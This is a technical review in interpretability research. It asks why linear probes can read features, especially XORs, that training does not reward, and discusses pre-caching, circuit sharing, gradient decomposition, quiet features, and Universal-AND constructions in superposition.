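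None of the three notions meets the conditions for an unrewarded feature. Commutativity is a property of the task, and a network that exploits it has about half as much to learn. Exploiting the identity also reduces what the network has to learn, but by less. Subgroups come closest to meeting the conditions, but Kvinge and colleagues point out that they can be part of an efficient method, since a network could do clock arithmetic by splitting it into arithmetic on smaller clocks. In the MLPs, subgroup membership was also easy to read from the input, which had a separate entry for each element.

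The comparison with random sets has a further weakness. If two elements belong to a subgroup, their product does too, and the product is what the network learns to output. Suppose the subgroup is half the group, as the rotations are. A probe that uses only the product, and predicts "both inside" whenever the product is inside, is right about every pair with both elements in the subgroup and about two-thirds of the other pairs. Its accuracy is 83 per cent if both kinds of pair count equally. This strategy barely helps with a random set, because the products of its elements can fall anywhere. Some or all of the advantage for subgroups could therefore come from the network's output, which would also explain why the advantage was clearest in later layers.

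### The nearest experiments to the proposal

No published experiment appears to have trained networks on a task that meets all five conditions for an XOR and then probed for that XOR. *Compressed Computation* rewarded the AND of every pair, so every XOR in it was rewarded too. It also derived its XOR readout from the learned circuit and did not test a separate probe. Three other experiments come close, each in a different way.

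Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, trained networks with one hidden layer to give two yes-or-no labels to four clusters of points. Each cluster had a different combination of labels, so the only other way to split the clusters into two pairs was by the XOR of the labels. In ReLU networks, about half the neurons came to respond mainly to a single cluster. These neurons detect a combination of the two labels, which helps make the XOR readable. Networks with tanh neurons, whose output levels off at both ends, did not develop this selectivity. In a simpler version with one label, the splits that the network was not trained on became easier to decode during training with ReLU and harder with tanh. The nonlinearity is therefore one of the settings to vary. But the cluster centres were random points in a high-dimensional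 space, so the XOR was already readable from the input, and the ReLU networks may only have preserved it.

In a synthetic task, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random later place in half the strings, independently of the answer. Probes could tell whether a string contained a c well above chance. They did less well on networks with fewer hidden units, although those networks did the main task equally well. The design guarantees that the feature is independent of the answer, but the c is already a letter in the input, so the result shows what networks fail to discard, not what they compute.

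Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closest to running this experiment directly, in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*. They took 32 numerical properties of permutations (orderings of the numbers 1 to n), such as how many numbers are in their own place, and split them into two pools of 16. They trained four-layer transformers on 1 to 16 properties from one pool, then used linear probes to predict the properties in the other pool.

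| Properties in training | Variance explained (R²) for excluded properties |
|---|---|
| none (untrained network) | 0.215 |
| 1 | 0.207 |
| 2 | 0.259 |
| 4 | 0.272 |
| 8 | 0.308 |
| 16 | 0.301 |

When a network was trained on one property, the excluded properties were no more readable than in a network with random weights. They became modestly more readable as the number of trained properties increased to eight. In a similar experiment on whole numbers, readability rose from 0.200 with one task to 0.371 with 16 in transformers, but there was no such trend in MLPs. Meng and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, so networks with more tasks saw fewer examples of each.

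The interference account predicts the rise with the number of tasks, but the excluded properties were not independent of the trained ones. In any permutation of n numbers, the counts of numbers larger than, smaller than and equal to their positions add up to n, so training on two of these counts rewards the third. The researchers deliberately allowed related properties to fall into different pools because they were studying how tasks help one another. A larger set of training tasks is more likely to include one related to an excluded property, which could produce the same rise without any interference.

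## Could training reward the feature indirectly?

Related tasks are one way that training can reward a feature no output requires. Transformers add others, because later positions read what earlier positions have computed, and all positions share the same weights. A feature can therefore seem useless at the position where a probe finds it, but exist because it lowers the loss at other positions.

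### Useless now, useful later

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, built a task in which training rewards a feature indirectly. At each position n, the network receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. When the switch is off, the correct output is xₙ. When it is on, the correct output is sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀), a sum over the ten previous positions. sin(10xₙ) is never part of the answer at position n, but computing ten sines at once within a layer is much harder than computing one at each position and combining the results at later positions.

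Two-layer transformers learned the easier method. After the first layer, linear probes could read sin(10xₙ) at position n. They could not have read it from the input, because the correlation between xₙ and sin(10xₙ) is below 10⁻²⁰. This happened even with p = 0.01, when about 90 per cent of the sines are never used in any answer. The value was still present after the second layer, where only the output step remained and nothing could use it.

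Wu and colleagues coined the term "pre-caching" for this. They contrasted it with "breadcrumbs", features that the model computes for the prediction at one position and that happen to help at later positions too. A transformer uses its vector at each position both to store context for later tokens and to predict the next one. In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) found that giving each function its own weights leaves information about the previous token mainly in the storage half.

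An XOR task can produce the same effect. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on streams of bits in which two random bits are always followed by their XOR. The first random bit in each group doesn't help the network predict the second, but the network needs it one step later to predict the XOR. An ideal observer of this stream passes through 36 distinct states of belief about the pattern, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. The transformers' activations distinguished such states. Distances between states in the activations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions.

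However, regression recovered the belief states only from the activations of all layers together, not from any single layer. Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer with handwritten weights that solves the task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. So the information's later usefulness can explain why it is there, but doesn't fully explain why a linear probe can read it.

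### Splitting the gradient

Rofin and colleagues used this idea to account exactly for the training signal. Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient of the loss, which measures how a small change in the weight would change the loss. The training program calculates the gradient by tracing every route by which the weight affects the loss.

Choose a position i and a layer k, and let r be the residual stream there. Let Lⱼ be the loss on the prediction made at position j. A stop-gradient on r leaves all the network's outputs unchanged but treats r as a constant in the gradient calculation, so the calculation ignores every route that passes through r. Write Lⱼˢᵍ for the loss at j with this stop in place, and ∇ for the gradient. The total gradient then splits into

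- direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢˢᵍ
- pre-cached = Σ (∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼˢᵍ), summed over all positions j other than i
- shared = Σ ∇Lⱼˢᵍ, summed over all positions j.

When you add them, the terms with the stop cancel and the ordinary gradient remains. The split involves no approximation.

The direct part contains the routes from r to the prediction at its own position. The pre-cached part contains the routes from r to predictions at later positions. Earlier predictions cannot depend on r, because a transformer of this kind computes each prediction only from the current and earlier positions. The shared part contains the routes that avoid r. These can still change what r contains, because the weights that compute r at position i also compute the corresponding vectors at every other position. If a feature is useful at position 15, training strengthens the weights that compute it there, and the same weights then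 compute it at position 5. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing.

The shared part is whatever remains, so it includes more than its name suggests. Suppose a later position reads a feature from position i after layer 1, and the feature is still in the residual stream at layer 2. An analysis of layer 2 counts the reward for that feature as shared, because the route to the loss left position i before layer 2. The leftover sines in Wu and colleagues' networks would also count as shared.

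### Switching off the indirect signals

Training networks without these signals can show whether they matter. Myopic training, which Wu and colleagues introduced, removes pre-caching. Each position still reads earlier positions as usual, but training ignores the effect of earlier activations on later loss, so it doesn't reward computing something at one position only for use at another.

To remove circuit sharing, Rofin and colleagues used one set of weights for the positions up to some point in the sequence and a separate set for the positions after it, which they call an untied network. The second set can still use what the first has produced, so untying alone does not prevent pre-caching. With both changes, the later part of the sequence cannot affect the weights used in the earlier part.

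The experiments covered all four combinations on two tasks. In *Majority*, the network sees ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten tokens drawn from whichever were the most frequent. The feature is "the most frequent token so far". In *Conditioned Majority*, the last ten tokens are drawn from those that most often followed the token A in the first ten, and the feature is "the previous token is A". A two-layer transformer can solve this by marking every token that follows an A in its first layer and counting the marked tokens in its second. In both tasks the first ten tokens are random, so neither feature helps to predict the next token until the tenth position.

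The networks had two layers of width 128, and the researchers trained them from ten random starts. The accuracies below are for the first token of the second phase.

| Training | Indirect signals reaching the first phase | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | pre-cached and shared | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Untied | pre-cached | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic | shared | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic and untied | neither | 0.96 | 0.76 |

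Linear probes on the residual stream after the first layer did worst in the networks that were both myopic and untied, and restoring either signal made the features easier to read. This supports the claim that the later reward produces much of the representation in the first phase. Myopic networks probably fail on Conditioned Majority because marking the tokens after A mainly helps later positions, so without pre-caching, training does little to reward the first layer for marking them.

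The probes may still score above zero in the networks with neither signal. An attention head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens writes their average into the residual stream, and this average contains the count of each token. A head with small random weights does roughly that before any training. A probe can therefore partly read "the most frequent token so far" from an untrained network, so only the differences between the four kinds of network are evidence about whether training rewards the feature indirectly.

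Myopic training may also remove more than pre-caching. Attention heads read an earlier position through a key and a value, two vectors computed from that position's residual stream. Wu and colleagues blocked the gradient before this computation, so the weights for keys and values could still learn from the loss at later positions. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it afterwards, which would leave those weights to learn only from each position's attention to itself. Their myopic networks could then have performed worse partly because their attention was poorly trained. This might help explain why myopic training raised the loss much more in their study. It raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 in their tiny language models, which were trained on children's stories, but only from 3.28 to 3.40 in the GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters that Wu and colleagues studied. The comparison is loose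 because the models and texts also differed.

### Tracing a feature through training

Removing a signal changes the network, so Rofin and colleagues also developed a way to measure the contribution of each signal in an ordinary training run. They first train a network to the end and fit a linear probe, whose weights w give the direction of the feature. For any earlier stage of training, they define the feature mismatch as

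R = ½ (w · r_now − w · r_final)²,

where r_now and r_final are the residual streams that the two versions of the network produce for the same input. The influence of one part of the gradient, G, is the inner product ∇R · G. It is positive when a training step based on G brings the probe's reading closer to its final value.

Suppose the probe reads 0.2 for some input at the start of training and 1.0 at the end. The mismatch then starts at ½ × 0.8² = 0.32 and ends at zero. Each training step raises or lowers the mismatch slightly, and the method divides that change among the direct, pre-cached and shared parts. With plain gradient descent and small steps, the influences over the whole run, multiplied by the step size, add up to about 0.32.

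This requires training the network twice. The direction w and the final activations are known only after the first run, so the researchers repeat it with the same starting weights and the same order of examples, and compute the influences during the second run. Storing every gradient from the first run would avoid the repetition but take an enormous amount of disk space. They also adapted the method to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which uses a running average of past gradients and scales the step for each weight separately. They keep a separate average for each part of the gradient and apply the same scaling to all of them, so that the parts still add up to Adam's full step.

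On Majority, the influence was mostly shared in the first phase and changed at the tenth token, where the feature first becomes useful for the next prediction. On Conditioned Majority, pre-caching accounted for the feature in untied networks, but ordinary networks showed no clear pattern. Rofin and colleagues suspect that the ordinary networks learned a shortcut instead of the two-step method. If so, some of them may not have used the intermediate feature that the task was designed to require.

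The method applies only to features that lie along a single direction. It assumes that the mismatch changes linearly during each training step, which is accurate only for small steps. Because w comes from the finished network, the method cannot trace a feature that the network learned and then lost. Few people can afford to train a large model twice. For Gemma 2, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues instead compared how much removing a feature changed the next prediction with how much it changed later ones. That comparison describes the finished model and its immediate surroundings, not how training produced it.

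### Othello squares that do not affect the next move

Their most informative test used Othello. Linear probes can recover much of the board from a network that predicts legal moves, but some stones don't affect which moves are legal. Vafa, Chang and colleagues had found in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) that models trained on Othello tend to treat different boards alike if the same moves are legal on them. When they retrained a model to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the board it produced allowed exactly the right moves. Why, then, do such models represent the irrelevant squares?

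Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on about 5 million random games. They called an occupied square useful on a given board if flipping its stone's colour would change which moves are legal, and useless otherwise. Probes read useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap widened with depth. They then measured influence for the 16 central squares at every fourth move. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals.

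| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, while the pre-cached and shared influences are both positive. This explains why the network represents these squares, but less well than useful ones. Most of the influence comes from circuit sharing. At the midpoints of the intervals, the combined influence is 7.2, with about 6.4 from circuit sharing, 1.8 from pre-caching, and a slightly negative direct part.

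The evidence comes from a single training run, and the results for individual squares were noisy and changed during the game. Probes recovered the board much less accurately from a myopic version of the network, which gives some further support. But that version also trained less stably and never predicted moves as accurately, so the weaker probe results may not be due to myopia alone.

None of these squares is an example of an unrewarded feature. The definition of "useless" applies to one square on one board. The same stone in the same place may decide which moves are legal in another game, or later in the same game, and a network that never tracked that square would do worse there. To show that a feature is unrewarded, a researcher would have to show that it is useless on every input, not just on those where the probe finds it.

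### Features that arrive before the loss falls

A feature can also be useless for most of training and become valuable at the end. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* describes transformers trained on ten tasks: binary addition and multiplication, a majority vote among four majority votes, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, choosing activities that do not overlap, and five graph problems, such as finding the shortest path. On six of the tasks, the loss at first improved little or not at all as computation increased, then fell abruptly.

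The team looked for intermediate steps of the standard algorithms. When adding two numbers, for example, the network writes the answer one bit at a time, starting with the lowest. At each bit, the team looked for *carry*, the bit carried into the place just written, and *first_operand*, the bit of the first number that the network needs for the next place. They fitted linear probes at every position and layer on 10,000 examples, then did the same for a network with the same architecture but random weights.

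In the addition, multiplication and largest-sum tasks, probes beat the random-weight baseline for early positions while the loss was still on its plateau. In breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from one point, probes beat the baseline for later positions first. The researchers call features that appear before the loss drops "quiet" and those that appear during or after the drop "loud".

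The baseline rules out random layers alone making the carry readable, but a linear probe could still read the carry from copies of the input bits, just as it can read an AND or an OR. This is possible because the carry into a given place is on exactly when the lower parts of the two numbers add up to at least a certain value, which is a threshold on a weighted sum of those bits. During the plateau, the network may have been learning to gather the right bits rather than to compute carries.

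To find out whether trained networks used these features, the researchers removed them. For a probe with weights w and constant c, they replaced the residual stream x with

x − ((w · x + c) / ‖w‖²) w,

which is the smallest change that makes the probe give each answer a probability of one half. For comparison, they removed random directions.

| Task (size) | Feature | Loss with nothing removed | Feature removed | Random direction removed |
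|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (16 bits) | carry | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition (32) | carry | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.030 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition (64) | carry | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.046 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Addition (16) | first_operand | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition (32) | first_operand | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Addition (64) | first_operand | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0032 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
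| Multiplication (16) | carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Multiplication (16) | first_operand | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Largest sum (64 numbers) | previous number is negative | 0.0046 | 0.014 | 0.0063 |
| Breadth-first search (11 points) | queue of points to visit | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |

Removing the carry clearly harms addition, unlike removing a random direction. In 16-bit addition, the loss rises about 40-million-fold, to 0.031, but the increase is that large only because the loss started so close to zero. A network that guessed every bit of the answer would have a loss of about 0.69, so this network still gets most bits right and must have another way to get the carry information.

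Removing first_operand has no effect on 16-bit addition, makes the network worse than guessing at 32 bits, and has a small effect at 64 bits. A network cannot add without the first number, so the 16-bit result must mean only that the network did not depend on that direction at that layer. Someone who knew only the 16-bit result, and not what the task required, could easily have mistaken the feature for one that training did not reward.

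These ablations were on networks that had already learned the tasks, so they show that the features eventually matter, but not why they appeared during the plateau. The researchers suggest that the tasks are nearly all-or-nothing because getting some carries right reduces the loss very little until the network has learned the rest of the procedure. But training can follow even a very small reduction in loss.

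Other work on small networks points the same way. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list, with sums wrapping round at 17. While the loss barely moved, the network was already shifting its attention towards the numbers it needed. Artificially strengthening attention to the right positions shortened this plateau, and weakening it made the plateau longer. So the hidden shift in attention was part of the network's progress towards the solution.

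In the clearest case of learning at a flat loss, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026, *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*) trained networks with one hidden layer on addition on a 31-hour clock. In all 20 runs, the training loss varied by less than 8 per cent over 7,500 updates, while accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to above 90 per cent. At each update, the training method shrinks the weights slightly and then adds a step of fixed length, however small the gradient is. The weights can therefore keep moving in response to a very weak signal, and a flat loss curve does not mean that training has stopped rewarding anything.

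After the transition, many quiet features also became harder to read again in the networks trained with the most computation. The researchers suggest that these networks may have switched to other representations, but did not test this. A feature that has faded by the end of training may still have helped the network reach its final solution, so its absence from that solution doesn't show that training never rewarded it.

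### What remains

To claim that training doesn't reward a feature, researchers must therefore rule out three possibilities: the network uses the feature at a later position, the same parameters are used in a case where the feature is useful, or the feature is a step towards a solution the network learns later.

Careful task design can rule out both later use of the feature and a role as a stepping stone, if the experimenter follows training until the network reaches an efficient solution. Myopic training is a weaker way to rule out later use, because it may damage the network in other ways.

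Shared parameters are harder to rule out as an explanation, because the network uses the same weights for every input and every position. Untying the weights across positions helps only when the cases where the feature is useful and the cases where it is useless occur in separate parts of the sequence.

Two kinds of feature remain after these exclusions. Some are inherited, meaning that the input or the random starting weights already made them readable and nothing in training favored removing them. The letter c in Ravichander and colleagues' strings is an example. Others are by-products of rewarded computation, as the incidental explanation proposes. If the same neurons help to compute "bits 1 and 2 are both on" and "bits 3 and 4 are both on", they may also respond in a particular way when bits 2 and 3 are on together, which would make the XOR of bits 2 and 3 readable although no target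 involves it. The sines that lingered in Wu and colleagues' networks fit neither kind because training built them for a use, even though nothing rewarded keeping them afterward.

Splitting the gradient cannot identify these by-products. In a network with one hidden layer and no sequence of positions, every signal that can change the hidden activations is direct. The direct part also includes routes through the whole activation vector, not just through the direction of the feature under study. If training makes a neuron detect an AND, and an XOR becomes readable as a result, the XOR can show a positive direct influence even though it contributed nothing to the answer. The method of Rofin and colleagues shows which predictions drove the changes that produced a feature, but not whether the feature improved those predictions.

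## Can weights be written by hand so that the feature comes free?

Hoagy's second proposal leaves out training, which avoids a problem with splitting the gradient: that method cannot separate a by-product from a feature that training built for a purpose. If a person wrote a network's weights to compute something other than the XOR of two inputs, a probe might still be able to read the XOR. Neither training effort nor a hidden reward could explain that result, because nothing adjusted the weights to lower a loss. Researchers have written weights of this kind, but they did so to find out how much a narrow layer can compute.

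### The Universal-AND problem

Hänni, Mendel, Vaintrob and Chan set out the problem in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. A single layer of ReLU neurons receives m bits, of which at most s are on at once, where s is much smaller than m. The layer solves the problem if, for every pair of bits, some weighted sum of the neurons' outputs plus a constant stays within a small error ε of the pair's AND on every allowed input. With 100 bits, this must hold for 4,950 pairs.

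A threshold on a + b separates the case where AND is true from the others, but the error limit requires a value close to 0 or 1, and no weighted sum of a and b plus a constant can get closer than 1/4 to the AND on every input. The best attempt, (a + b)/2 − 1/4, gives −1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 when zero, one and two of the inputs are 1, where the right answers are 0, 0 and 1. A layer with ε below 1/4 must therefore have done some nonlinear computation.

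The obvious solution uses one neuron, ReLU(a + b − 1), for each pair of bits. It is exact, but the number of neurons grows with the square of the number of bits.

### Connecting neurons to random groups of inputs

The sparse construction needs far fewer neurons when m is large. Each neuron's weight on each input is 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise, and its bias is −1. Its output is therefore the number of inputs it connects to that are on, minus one, or zero if none is on. To read a AND b, you average the outputs of the neurons connected to both a and b.

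One example has 100 bits with three on at a time, 1,000 neurons and p = 0.1. About ten of the neurons connect to both a and b.

- If a and b are both on, each of the ten outputs at least 1. The third active bit also reaches about one in ten of them, so the average is about 1.1.
- If only a is on, each of the ten outputs zero unless it also has a connection to one of the other two active bits. The average is about 0.2.
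- If neither is on, a neuron needs connections to at least two of the three active bits. The average is about 0.03.

A threshold of 0.65 usually gives the right answer. All the errors are upwards, because no weight is negative.

Sparsity keeps these errors small. If 50 of the 100 bits were on, a typical neuron would have about five active inputs. Nearly every neuron would then be above its threshold, so the layer would behave like a linear one, and no probe can read an AND accurately, or an XOR at all, from a linear layer.

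For the general proof, Hänni and colleagues set p to (log m)²/√d, where d is the number of neurons. Each pair then shares about (log m)⁴ neurons. A fraction p of these also connect to any given third input, and p shrinks as the layer gets wider. If s is fixed, the error is at most about (log m)⁴/√d, so the layer needs about (log m)⁸/ε² neurons.

That number grows very slowly with m, but it is large even when m is small. If the proof's unspecified constants are all 1, then 100 bits and an error of 0.1 require about 20 million neurons, compared with 4,950 for the obvious solution. On the same assumption, the construction uses fewer neurons only above about 400,000 bits. The 1,000-neuron example is smaller because it allows larger errors and occasional failures.

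The inputs can also be in superposition. The layer's weights then approximately recover each bit from its direction and apply the random connections in a single step. Overlaps between the directions add interference, so the layer has to be wider. The paper's abstract gives a width of about m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, but the theorem for a single layer requires only about √m/ε². The larger figure also appears in a theorem about chaining many such layers, with layers in between that clean up the accumulated errors. For a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000 and √m is 1,000, while the number of pairs is about 500 billion.

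### From AND to XOR

Nothing in this construction is there to compute XOR. But for any two bits,

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b).

A linear probe that can read a, b and a AND b can also read a XOR b, because a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b). The first section used this identity with a neuron dedicated to a single AND. It works just as well when the AND is read approximately from many neurons that are also used for other pairs.

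If each of the three readings is within ε of the truth, their errors add up to at most 4ε in the XOR, so an ε below 1/8 guarantees that a threshold at ½ separates the two cases. The strict definition matters here because replacing the AND with its best linear approximation, whose error is 1/4, makes the right-hand side ½ for every input, and then no threshold can separate the cases.

The sparse construction makes the AND of a and b available, but not always a and b themselves. When only one bit is on, every neuron has at most one active input and outputs zero, so the activations are the same as when no bits are on. If that one bit is a, the XOR of a and b is true, but no probe can distinguish this case from the one with no bits on by reading the neurons alone. For the XOR to come free, the network must carry the inputs past the layer so that the probe can read both the inputs and the neurons.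 A transformer does this by default, because the layer adds its output to a residual stream that still contains the input.

The exception is when exactly s bits are on in every input, with s at least 2. The ANDs of a with every other bit then add up to s − 1 when a is on and 0 when it is off. Dividing that sum by s − 1 gives a, so a is a weighted sum of ANDs and the neurons alone are enough.

The same reasoning bears on Shah's decay postulate, that accidental XORs weaken as they involve more features. A three-way XOR requires the AND of all three bits:

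a XOR b XOR c = a + b + c − 2(ab + ac + bc) + 4abc,

where ab means a AND b. Only neurons with connections to all three bits can supply abc. In the example with 1,000 neurons, a pair shares about ten neurons and a triple about one. Every further bit divides the number by ten, so in this construction accidental XORs do decay, and quickly.

### Four types of neuron

A smaller example shows an XOR coming free from the neurons alone. Each neuron has a weight of either 0.1 or −0.25 on each input, and a bias of 0.05. These are roughly the values that training produced in *Compressed Computation*, but the arithmetic is the same if a person chooses them. For any two inputs a and b, there are four types of neuron:

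- type A has 0.1 on both inputs;
- type B1 has 0.1 on a and −0.25 on b;
- type B2 has −0.25 on a and 0.1 on b;
- type C has −0.25 on both.

The table gives the output of each type when all other inputs are off.

| a | b | A | B1 | B2 | C | AND: 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | XOR: (20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
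| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The XOR readout is B1 + B2 − 2C. B1 outputs 0.15 when only a is on, and B2 outputs 0.15 when only b is on. When both bits are on, the large negative weight holds B1 and B2 at zero. Their sum would therefore give XOR, except that it is 0.1 when both bits are off. Subtracting 2C removes this 0.1.

Here the probe doesn't need a separate copy of the inputs, because it can read a as 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C, and b by the same formula with B1 and B2 exchanged. Substituting these and the AND readout into a + b − 2(a AND b) gives exactly the XOR readout in the table. The weights were chosen to make the AND readable, but the four columns are linearly independent, so each of the sixteen true-or-false functions of a and b can be read as a linear combination of the four types.

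*Compressed Computation* gives the weights for both readouts. The XOR column and the noise and interference figures below are calculated from those weights and do not appear in the paper.

Suppose the averages of the four types each contain independent noise with the same variance. The noise variance of a readout is then proportional to the sum of its squared weights. That sum is 4 × 4² = 64 for the AND and (20/3)² × (1 + 1 + 4) ≈ 267 for the XOR, so the XOR readout has about 4.2 times the noise variance. Averaging over 4.2 times as many neurons would remove the difference. If the probe may also add a constant, the best readouts have less noise and the ratio falls to about 3.5. In the trained network, where about three-quarters of the weights were positive, type C contains only one neuron in sixteen. If every neuron is equally noisy, the ratio rises to about 7.3, because the XOR readout relies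 heavily on type C.

Other active inputs cause some errors that averaging over more neurons can't remove. Suppose again that three-quarters of the weights are 0.1, and that two other bits are on. Even with unlimited neurons, the XOR readout then averages 1.31 when one of a and b is on and 0.75 when both are, so the gap between true and false shrinks from 1 to 0.56. A threshold of 0.9 still works, but the XOR is considerably more fragile than it looks in the clean table.

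### Random weights

Because nobody chooses random weights to compute anything, they avoid a possible objection to hand-written weights, which is that writing weights to compute ANDs is almost the same as writing them to compute the XOR.

Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with zero biases and random weights, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, solves the Universal-AND problem. To read a AND b, you add the outputs of neurons whose weights on a and b have the same sign, subtract the outputs of the rest, and rescale. If both bits are on, weights with the same sign reinforce each other, so the total input varies more widely across these neurons than across those whose signs differ. A ReLU outputs more on average when its input varies more widely, so the same-sign group has the higher average output. If either bit is off, the two groups have the same average and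 cancel. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

You can also read the bit a from the same neurons by adding the outputs of those with a positive weight on a and subtracting the outputs of the others. The XOR therefore comes free without copying the inputs, but the scale of the AND reading depends on how many other bits are on. The detailed proof assumes that inputs have roughly the same length, which for bits means that roughly the same number are on. Without that assumption, the construction takes three layers instead of one.

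Hänni and colleagues argue from this result that a probe may detect concepts that the network never uses in later computation, and that this could explain Marks's findings in the XOR puzzle. They did not test this explanation on a language model. They also warn that a direction that explains, say, 80 per cent of the variance may not be strong evidence that a model uses the concept.

Some small experiments support the theory. In *Compressed Computation*, a network whose first layer of 10,000 neurons was frozen at its random starting weights learned a pattern of readout weights similar to that of a fully trained network. Training the first layer too reduced the loss only by a constant factor. The researchers who posed the Universal-AND problem informally tried a layer of 100 neurons, training readouts for both ANDs and XORs. The errors were about as small with a frozen random layer as with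 a trained one. The researchers considered this weak evidence because they had not decided how small an error should count as success.

*Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) describes a similar result for classifying artificial data into two classes. Probes on both hidden layers of a small network were perfectly accurate in all five trials before any training and stayed perfect throughout it. This held for ReLU neurons and for neurons that square their input.

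Fabien Roger's test with ten random ReLU layers was less favourable, since XORs became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. A counting argument explains why. If the bits are independent and each is on half the time, the XORs of different pairs are uncorrelated. For any set of uncorrelated features, the shares of variance explained by linear readouts from d activations cannot add up to more than d. With 1,000 different bits in 1,000 dimensions there are 499,500 XORs, so the average share is at most 0.2 per cent, whatever the layers do. If the same 1,000 dimensions hold 50 copies each of 20 bits, there are only 190 XORs, and the limit does not restrict how well they can be read.

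The limit also applies to LLaMA-2-13B. Its residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, so linear readouts could fully explain the XORs of all pairs drawn from at most about 100 independent, evenly split features. The strong form of Marks's claim therefore cannot hold for many such features, even if it covers only XORs of pairs.

Sparse features can avoid this limit because small errors don't cross a threshold. Suppose that 3 of 100 bits are on at a time. The AND of two given bits is then true about once in 1,650 inputs, with a standard deviation of only 0.025. A readout with a typical error of 0.05 can separate true from false every time, even though its errors have more variance than the AND itself. An experimenter who measured only the variance explained could report that the feature is absent. For sparse inputs, it is therefore better to test the probe with a threshold, on a set with enough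 examples of each of the four combinations of the two bits.

### How many features can a layer compute?

A threshold can read an AND from a random code with relatively few dimensions. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many are needed in *The Ball and the Box*. They store m bits along random directions, with k of them on, and read each pair with a threshold on the sum of the two directions. When k is small relative to m, a threshold of 3/2 needs about 16k log m dimensions for the expected number of wrong outputs to approach zero, but only half as many for every output to be right with high probability. The two figures differ because the readings share features, so a few unlucky draws produce many errors each and raise the average. Choosing the best threshold reduces the figures to about 4k log m and 2k log m. No single threshold on a + b can read an XOR.

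Computing features so that a later layer can use them takes more neurons. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a network needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons to compute m′ chosen ANDs, where m′ is the number of outputs, not inputs. There are so many ordered lists of m′ pairs that specifying one takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits, and the network's weights must contain that information. A layer that maps n neurons to n neurons has n² weights, so if each weight stores a fixed number of bits and there are only a few layers, n must be at least about the square root of m′ log m′. For a million ANDs, this is roughly 4,500 neurons if the unspecified constant is 1. Adler and Shavit also give a design that needs only about √m′ · log m′ neurons, so the lower bound is close to the true minimum. Merely storing m′ features can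 take as few as log m′ dimensions.

The Universal-AND layer doesn't break this limit, even though it computes about m²/2 ANDs with a width that grows only with powers of log m. The readout, not the layer, determines which ANDs are used, and the neuron count excludes the readout's weights. In a probing experiment the probe is the readout, so the probe's weights contain the information about which pair's XOR to read, and the network dedicates no capacity to that particular XOR.

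### From constructions to trained networks

The constructions prove that an XOR can be readable even when the weights were not designed to compute it, but not that this is why XORs are readable in trained networks. Shi and colleagues point out that training is not guaranteed to find the weights of a formal construction, and that later layers may not use a feature even when it is readable.

The first objection is weaker against random weights, since training usually starts from them and doesn't have to find them. But it still partly applies, because training then changes the weights and could remove a feature they computed. The second objection supports the by-product explanation, which predicts an XOR that nothing uses.

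Probes could not read the XOR from Marks's shuffled copy of LLaMA-2-13B, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. One possible reason is that the theorem guarantees only that a good readout exists, and its proof constructs the readout from the layer's weights. Marks's probes had to be trained on about 2,400 sentences in a space of 5,120 dimensions, and with so few examples a probe can easily miss a faint direction. But the same number of sentences was enough for the original model, so training the model must have made the XOR easier to find, which random mixing alone doesn't explain.

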